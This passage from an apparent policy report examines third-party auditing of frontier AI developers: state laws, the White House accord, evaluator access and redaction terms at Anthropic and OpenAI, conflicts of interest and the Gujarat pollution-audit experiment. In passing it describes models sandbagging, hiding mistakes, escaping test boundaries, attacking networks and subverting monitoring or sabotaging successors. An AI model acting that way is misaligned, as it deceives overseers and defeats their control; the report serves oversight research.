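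The law is stricter about independence. Auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone to an audit who was employed by the company in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People working on an audit may not seek or negotiate a job with the company during the audit. Earlier drafts would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not.

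The auditor gives its report to the audited company and need not send it to the state or publish it. The report must describe any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor was given, a disclosure Illinois does not expressly require. Without it, an auditor that saw only selected documents might appear to have checked everything. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, after a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's standards on reports and independence, and their licensing board investigates complaints against them.

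The register will probably not cover the Illinois audits, because it appears to apply only to audits of compliance with California law. SB 53 does not require an audit, so in California the frontier developers will decide whether registered auditors examine their models.

### What New York leaves to the developer

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, covers much the same companies as the Illinois law. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, found that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in the New York and California laws. The main difference is Illinois's audit requirement. The RAISE Act requires large developers to describe in their framework how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, but it does not require an independent assessment.

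It also sets no qualifications for assessors and gives the regulator no right to their findings. Schwab complains that a developer can satisfy the law with either rigorous evaluators or consultants who only complete a checklist. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, but no outsider is responsible for checking whether it has. Developers report serious incidents to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which Schwab thinks lacks the necessary expertise.

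Schwab wants New York to require outsiders to check whether a developer follows its framework, repeat its capability tests, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the framework is good enough for the risks it addresses. The first is the only one Illinois clearly requires. Schwab thinks the last is perhaps the most important and also the hardest, because there is no authoritative standard for a good framework. She also wants some assessments done before a large training run, when a developer can still prevent a danger instead of having to detect it later.

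### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed a more ambitious role for private reviewers in a system she calls regulatory markets. According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, governments would license private regulators and hold them accountable for safety standards, and AI developers would have to pay these regulators for oversight. For instance, the government might limit how often a model may give useful help with a weapon. Each regulator would develop its own tests and rules for meeting that limit, and developers would choose between regulators. If a regulator's clients kept exceeding the limit, the government could withdraw its licence.

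The main attraction of private regulators is speed. The audits under Illinois's 2026 law start in 2028, by which time developers will probably have replaced their models several times. A private regulator could change a test within weeks of a new model's release. It could also pay experts more than a state agency could. Developers would pay for the oversight, and the government would pay only for supervising the regulators. Competition would push each regulator to find cheaper ways of reaching the same level of safety.

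But developers might also choose the regulator that asked least of them. LawAI makes this objection to the current proposals, in which the developer usually selects and pays its verifier, and argues for compulsory liability insurance instead. The threat of losing their licence is supposed to keep regulators from being lenient. This would work well for harms that happen often, such as fraud, because the government could compare the regulators' records. It would work much less well for catastrophes, because a strict regulator and a lenient one could both go years without one, and by the time their records differed, a catastrophe would already have happened. The government would have to judge regulators by near misses and its own spot checks, and would need many of the experts that the scheme was meant to save it from hiring.

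The small number of frontier developers makes this worse, because a regulator that lost one client might lose much of its income. A government could assign regulators to developers, though the regulators would then compete far less. The argument for using private expertise is therefore stronger than the argument for letting developers choose their regulators.

No state has built a full market of this kind. Illinois requires developers to buy an audit but does not license auditors. California will designate verifiers but does not require anyone to use them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would combine the two by requiring the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut is piloting a voluntary version in which a state department may approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of them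 would help a company in court but would not protect it completely.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, they were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Each also promised to appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

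The outsider is to assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This could reveal more than an audit of compliance with a framework, because a company can follow its framework on paper while its monitors miss half of its agents. However, the company decides what its controls are meant to do. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. It leaves the companies to develop standards among themselves. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also loose enough that Anthropic and OpenAI might count the evaluators already working inside the companies. The companies do not commit to publishing the findings or sending them to the government.

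*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and a court would have very little to enforce. The accord is not a statute or regulation, and it provides no penalties. It does not look like a contract either, since the companies made general promises and received nothing definite in return. The signers accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

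A company that lied about keeping its promise could still face legal action. The Illinois ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk takes effect in January 2027, a year before the audits begin. The state's Attorney General could then sue a large developer for claiming that an outside auditor had approved its safety controls when no audit had taken place.

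## What reviewers may see and what they may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have set what outside reviewers may see and publish in separate agreements with each evaluator, and the terms differ widely. The White House accord does not settle these questions. A reviewer can't find a problem in records the company withholds, and readers can't judge a finding if the company has removed the evidence for it.

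### What each kind of access adds

The simplest way for a reviewer to test whether a model could break into a company's network is to send prompts to the finished model and read the answers. This shows whether the model will carry out an attack for an ordinary customer. If the attack fails, the reviewer can't tell why, and limits on how many prompts a customer may send can leave too few attempts for a reliable result.

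Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, help explain a failure. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that traces can help an evaluator distinguish a real limit of ability from a refusal or a performance that only looks weak. For example, a trace might contain a workable plan of attack followed by a decision not to use it. But a trace contains only what the model writes down, so it can't prove that the model was trying its best.

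Reviewers can test a version without safeguards to find out what an attacker could do after getting past them. Developers can provide models that comply with any request, and can switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. Reviewers can also run the same tests on the public version and compare the results to estimate how much protection the safeguards give.

A model that never refuses may still be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, and a reviewer with the weights can investigate this by training the model further. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began, could not do this training with GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement that reliably judging the risks of the model at launch would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

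Checkpoints and training records help explain where a behaviour came from. If the finished model hides its mistakes, a reviewer can look for when that behaviour first appeared in training and check whether the graders had been rewarding it.

Reviewers need more than access to the model to learn what the company knows about it. Internal documents may show that the company left a worrying test result out of the system card, or that its monitors caught an agent attacking a network during ordinary work. Staff can tell reviewers things nobody wrote down, such as which logs are incomplete. They can also point out questions the reviewers didn't think to ask, which is why Von Arx, in an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, called interviews with employees important.

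### Access levels for the EU code

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models are asked to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Commission's power to compel access is separate. Appropriate access may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the code does not define these terms. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed an access level (AL) for each of the three.

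| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Term in the code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and answers, sometimes with reasoning traces | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal values as well | Substantial | The state of the art | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access, including further training | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

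Grey-box access adds, for example, log-probabilities, which show how probable each possible next word was. An evaluator who has them gets steadier scores than one who has to sample answers. Access to a version of the model without safeguards can still be black-box if the evaluator sees only its answers. Reviewers may also receive information such as training data, the company's own test results and details of its safeguards.

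Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate aspect of access, because evaluators need it to design their own tests and fix the ones that go wrong. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some other evaluations have lasted more than 20 working days.

"Best practice", the lowest level, describes what companies were already doing. The levels are limited because they are meant for tests of dangerous abilities. They don't cover interviews with staff or checks on whether employees follow safety procedures, which are major reasons for putting evaluators inside a company. A reviewer with AL3 access could know a model thoroughly and still know little about how the company uses it.

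### The pledges of September 2026

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei promised evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models' alignment during training. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk-assessment teams. They could approach employees directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

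Altman replied that "employee-like access" was a great idea and that OpenAI would "do the same". He gave no terms, so he was presumably promising Amodei's. Later that month OpenAI said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that assessors should control their findings. Access agreed in advance is narrower than an employee's, because an employee can usually follow a problem into another team's work without a new agreement.

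In the negotiations that followed, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The measures under discussion included company employees watching evaluators at work and a ban on evaluators working at two developers at the same time. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

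Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, while it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports, and said that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One of the sources said that Anthropic's position in some of the talks had changed by 8 October.

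### What the two companies agreed to

Anthropic announced three tiers of access on 15 October. According to Reuters, evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. In the middle tier they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The top tier adds employee-like access.

METR was the only evaluator in the top tier. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic encouraged staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds the model's architecture (the design of the network) because evaluators may also work for competitors. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, where the stakes justify it. Because METR can't ask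 about features it doesn't know about, employees will have to recognise when a design choice matters for safety.

SecureBio was in the lowest tier, although Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. Caution about a report on biological weapons is reasonable, but a right to approve the whole report goes further than a right to remove dangerous details.

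Accenture's position was less clear. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, Anthropic promised Accenture's evaluators access "comparable to an employee's" in September, with the details still to be worked out. In October Anthropic said that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. So far Anthropic has kept all or most of Amodei's pledge with one evaluator, METR.

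OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are based on specific assignments. Its announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

| Developer and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk teams do, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings without approval; Anthropic can redact narrow categories and METR can object publicly |
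| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Information for a narrow investigation | A review that needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Models' abilities, alignment and safeguards | Promised employee-like access, but less than METR in October | More limited rights than METR's in October |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone could detect it | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems; approved staff | Two reports, with redactions and a special rule for what employees say |
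| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
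| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work progresses, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR has less freedom at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had argued that an evaluator should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

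### Apollo's terms in detail

Apollo's agreement gives its six staff four months to assess four claims about subversion, which concern training incentives, strong tests, internal use and detection. Apollo will cover the claim about training incentives in one report and the other three claims in a second.

Each claim requires different evidence. To assess the claim about training, Apollo needs training data, checkpoints and records of how OpenAI intervened during training. To test whether a model can be provoked, it needs models and computing power. To say much about internal use, it needs monitoring records and some evidence that the monitors would have detected attempted subversion, because a record with no incidents isn't reassuring otherwise.

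For the work on training, OpenAI has promised all these materials, though it will share only selected models and checkpoints. It has also promised access to the researchers who can explain them. But it can withhold information if sharing it would create security risks, is technically infeasible or would compromise intellectual property. It also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

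Apollo also may not publish information from conversations with employees unless it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor stopped working for a week. Apollo could look for a gap in the logs and report any it found. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the failure. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited the conclusions.

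There is a reasonable case for this rule. Employees make mistakes, and an outside report that relied on one person's memory could mislead readers and be unfair to the company. The right to disclose a refusal also discourages OpenAI from refusing without a good reason. But readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, not what it was.

The restriction on contacts is harder to defend. An employee who has seen something alarming may not be on the approved list, and may be unwilling to talk if Apollo has to involve the company first. In October, METR proposed private interviews with staff. An evaluator could keep employees' names confidential and still check everything they said before publishing it, so OpenAI could have a rule about evidence without controlling which employees speak to evaluators.

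### Is this employee-like access?

Critics of OpenAI's programme object to its limits on outside assessors. Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and has given each of them different terms. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had the same access as employees and were not "hired to do a specific job".

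OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets them, but noted that the company did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord commits the company to much less than the pledge, since independent assessors can review a company's controls without anything like an employee's access.

The companies' strongest argument for restrictions is security. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who can retrain a model and study its filters learns how to get past them. An evaluator can also use log-probabilities to infer details of a model's design. People who work for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas between them, and a redaction rule can't prevent this because it applies only to publications.

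Some dangers come from the tests themselves. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries in incidents at two outside testing partners. It blamed the test configurations and controls, together with the models' growing abilities. Some cyber evaluations lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so an evaluator may be handling a more dangerous version than any customer gets.

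Evaluators can reduce these risks. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR uses code names for unreleased models and keeps a separate, restricted copy of its testing software for each evaluation. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. But precautions sometimes fail. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, although it believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive.

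Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and supervised reading rooms. Companies can reasonably object that these measures take up employees' time. But the measures would let an evaluator see more with less risk, and a company that hasn't tried them has a weaker case for withholding information.

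OpenAI also told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The lack of standards explains why the first agreements are uneven, but not why OpenAI chose a narrower scope than METR had proposed a month earlier or gave METR less than Anthropic had. OpenAI may have wanted a limited trial first, and if so, the next round of agreements should be broader.

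More access would also require more reviewers. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people at Anthropic would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the volume of internal material. A narrow assignment lets a small team examine one thing properly, but readers may take its result as a judgment of the whole company.

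### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, while it was negotiating with evaluators. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI said in a statement on 9 October that the three safety researchers it had fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). It said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It repeated that it was committed to embedding outside assessors.

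The researchers gave a different account. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only orally and without details, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers' joint letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

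The Wall Street Journal later reported, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, that the investigation began after a September article about Astra, a model whose design was said to improve performance but make its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of model designs, partly through disappearing messages, to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who had examined the Hugging Face incident. The three deny breaking any rules.

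The public evidence doesn't show who is right, because OpenAI has not said exactly what it thinks the researchers disclosed. A design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read is a valuable trade secret, but a safety evaluator would also want to know about it, so an employee who discusses it with an outsider may be both leaking a secret and helping to assess a risk.

The dismissals could therefore make interviews less useful even where a contract allows them. Wang warned that staff who work closely with outside safety groups might think they could be next. An approved list of contacts may reassure the people on it, if they also know which subjects they can discuss, but will probably make everyone else more cautious. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, but it was narrower than METR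 wanted.

### What a redaction rule has to allow

Evaluators should keep some of what they see confidential, because publishing all of it might reveal an unrepaired security flaw or help someone build a weapon. This creates a problem when the confidential information may also be the evidence for a conclusion.

Suppose a reviewer concludes that a developer would probably catch an agent sabotaging its work, but the developer removes from the report the figure for how much agent activity its monitors cover. The conclusion may be sound if they cover 99% of the activity, but probably isn't if they cover 40%. The rule must let the reviewer say that the coverage figure is missing and how far the conclusion depends on it. It must also let the reviewer say that the removal was unjustified, or the developer could hide an embarrassing figure by calling it a trade secret.

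A pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 fell well short of this. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices and could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that the company had missed. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so when the summary doesn't mention a problem, readers can't tell whether there was none or OpenAI removed it. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

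The August report on the Hugging Face incident had better terms. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR (2026) worked with it on how to describe the redactions. At the top of the report, METR states whether it believes important information is missing that the two sides could not agree on how to describe. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, the researchers said their main conclusions had stayed the same.

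A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that such a report isn't independent, since OpenAI could remove what it disliked and refuse access next time. This overstates OpenAI's control over the text, because a company with complete control could also have removed any warning that something was missing. Reviewers' fear of losing access is a stronger objection, and a rule about redactions can't remove that fear.

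Developers have sometimes accepted less control. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the industry-wide publication. At Anthropic, METR can object publicly to redactions without revealing what they cover. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. But OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, so readers could have to take an important finding on trust even if the report follows the rules.

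That trust is easier to justify if the reviewer has seen the missing material. For its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted report and discussed the redactions in the public version, so it could judge whether the hidden passages supported Anthropic's argument. METR's November review of Anthropic's claims about automated research also contains redactions, and readers need similar help assessing them.

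A reviewer can't assess material the company never handed over, so the report also has to say what the reviewer asked for and did not get, and which questions this left unanswered. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess in both of its reports on OpenAI.

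## Independence, conflicts of interest and competence

When OpenAI redacts the evidence for one of Apollo's findings, readers have to take the finding on trust. How much they should trust it depends on what Apollo stands to gain or lose and how competent its staff are. Readers need to judge these separately, because an evaluator with no financial interest in the result can still run a bad test, and a very able one may have reasons to be lenient.

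### How a conflict biases an honest reviewer

A reviewer has a conflict of interest when one answer would suit them better than another. This can lead to bribery or faked results, but it can also distort a review in which every sentence is true. Suppose an evaluator has two weeks at a developer and time to examine only one of two monitoring systems, one that the company is proud of and one that its engineers complain about. Either choice is defensible, but an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may lean towards the first. The evaluator also has to decide how many attempts to make before concluding that a model can't do something, and whether an ambiguous piece of behaviour counts as deception. If a slight preference for good relations influences all these decisions, the report could be much too favourable.

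The hope of repeat work is one reason an auditor may avoid publishing unfavourable findings. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many evaluators are small and may come to rely on regular contracts from a single developer. They cite Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud.

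An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies still needs access to their models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR's future as an auditor would depend partly on whether frontier companies were "keen to work with us". METR lists 22 risk assessments up to September 2026 and labels 19 of them "partnership". The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR could test without asking because their Chinese developers had published the weights. Outsiders cannot test Claude or GPT-6 Astra this way, so Anthropic and OpenAI can end an evaluator's work on their models by withdrawing access, even if they never paid for it.

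Past and future employment can also create conflicts of interest. An evaluator may later want a job at the company under review, as regulators sometimes do, and people who used to work there may own shares that they can't sell for some time. METR tries to make leaving less tempting with base salaries that its *Careers* page describes as "competitive with top AI labs", but a developer can also offer shares, which a nonprofit cannot.

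### The experiment in Gujarat

The effect of such pressures is usually hard to measure because nobody knows what an unbiased report would have said. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided this problem by measuring everything twice. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment, in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to test a different way of hiring auditors.

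Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and the average fee was only about 24,000 rupees. Most were textile plants, for which a proper audit cost roughly 40,000.

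The experiment covered 473 plants. The 240 control plants kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees, and the worst quarter earned 35,000. Near the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the control plants, without having warned the auditors.

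Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. This was clearest for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the re-checks found that 59% were. The auditors placed 73% of readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% in the re-checks. They also failed to report that some plants were very clean. An auditor who only wanted to flatter a client would have had no reason to hide that, so many auditors probably measured nothing and wrote down a number that would attract no attention.

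The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. At these plants, 39% of particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from accurate reports because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst violations. The share of plants within the limit hardly changed.

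In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant that had hired it. A stricter comparison, which also allows for differences in the plants' real emissions, gives a result in the same direction but with more statistical uncertainty. The experiment therefore probably worked by changing the incentives of existing auditors rather than by attracting more honest ones.

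Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, re-checks and accuracy pay, because the plants got them as a package. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests accuracy pay helped. The researchers doubt that a higher fee alone would have achieved much, since an unsupervised auditor could have kept the extra money.

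### How far the result carries over to AI

The trial is most relevant to audits like those Illinois will require, where the company chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Gujarat's rules were stricter in some ways, with certified auditors and a limit on how long each could keep a client, but they still failed badly. Duflo and colleagues believe that all markets for third-party audits share the underlying problem, although they warn that their results may not hold in other industries. Nobody has measured AI evaluators in a comparable way, and there is no reason to expect the same 29%.

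Another laboratory can check a pollution reading by using the same instruments. Some AI findings can be checked in a similar way. A second evaluator could repeat a hacking test on the same version of a model, and the developer need not know what the test contains. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". But no instrument measures whether a model would sabotage the training of its successor. If two reviewers disagree about that, neither one's judgment can serve as the standard for checking the other's, so nobody can pay them a bonus for accuracy.

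The trial also provides little evidence about bias in the choice of questions. Gujarat's regulations fixed which pollutants auditors measured and how they reported them, so an auditor who wanted to please a client had to falsify a number, whereas an AI evaluator can choose an easier question. Random assignment and central payment would weaken the motive to do so, but the trial did not test whether they would be enough to prevent it.

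Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas only a few companies build frontier models and only a few organisations can assess them. An evaluator that offends one developer may lose much of its potential work. But everyone in the field would hear about a falsified report, and the evaluator might never recover. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in concentrated markets, but think recent American history shows that it isn't reliable without a regulator. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That applies to an embedded evaluator, who may need months to understand a developer's systems.

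Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down. But a truthful report about an AI company may go to a board committee or onto a website without anyone being required to act on it.

### Who pays the evaluators, and who used to employ them

METR is the best-known evaluator that refuses fees. It says it runs on donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and turns down donations made by their employees or at their direction. It does accept "significant free tokens", which means free use of the companies' models, for its own research as well as for evaluations. CNBC reported that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR could use that money to buy a good deal of computing if a company withdrew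 the free tokens, but not to buy access to an unreleased model, so its reliance on companies for access is probably the more serious conflict.

METR also has financial ties to governments. The UK AI Security Institute is among its donors, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. METR also reviews the companies that the office regulates. It says it discloses any unmitigated conflict in the reports concerned. However, under its confidentiality policy, some information about funding and relations with laboratories may be secret, so outsiders may not see every tie.

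Donations can give an evaluator some reason to find danger, just as payment from a developer can give it some reason not to. METR's stated purpose includes giving early warning that people may lose control of AI, and its donors presumably support it because they take that danger seriously. Paying evaluators through a central body with no view on whether the AI is dangerous would help reduce both biases.

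Apollo Research, by contrast, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value, because it thinks evaluation should become an established industry like others. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it does not accept grants or investments outside the work contract from companies it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which may make a profit but also has a stated public purpose.

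The Gujarat result supports part of this policy. Auditors there charged less than an honest audit costs to carry out, and the cheap audits were mostly worthless. But a ban on outcome-based fees does not remove the hope of being rehired, which gave auditors in Gujarat one of their main reasons to be lenient.

Other assessors have closer commercial ties. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business. It said it did this because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors. Even if a sale never happens, the owners of a young company may not want to publish something that puts off a likely buyer. Vals AI is a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry-specific work. It grew from eight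 employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, and its investors will expect it to find customers.

People also move between AI companies and outside oversight. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits and endorsed the Illinois bill that made them compulsory. A former insider knows where a company's weak points are likely to be, but may also keep old loyalties or grievances that readers cannot measure.

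### The EU panel's rules on conflicts

According to Stieffatre, in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, the EU bars members of its Scientific Panel from jobs and contracts with AI providers and makes their declarations of interest public. The ban covers only relationships that could affect a member's independence, so the Commission has some discretion in applying it.

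Marius Hobbhahn, who sits on the panel and runs Apollo, may require that judgment. The agreement to work inside OpenAI is with Apollo rather than with him personally, so he complies on a narrow reading. A wider reading would exclude the head of almost any organisation that tests frontier models for their developers. The narrow reading seems more sensible, provided he declares the relationship and takes no part in the panel's work on OpenAI.

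The ban applies only during the term of office, so it would not by itself stop a member from taking a job at a developer soon afterwards, or from hoping for one while on the panel. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors, and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships.

### Testing the remedies against Gujarat

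| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | Who re-checks the work | Is accuracy rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges, for a fifth of readings | Yes, in the second year |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | The developer | Open, but no payment may depend on the findings | Nobody, though several evaluators may compare conclusions | No |
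| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers and donors, through the fund | Not settled | No |
| UK "skilled person" review | The regulator, or the firm with the regulator's approval | The firm | Nobody routinely, though the regulator judges the report | No |
| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, if it thinks it worthwhile | Yes, because a bad estimate costs the insurer money |

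The open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published in September 2026 sets out five minimum conditions for embedding evaluators:

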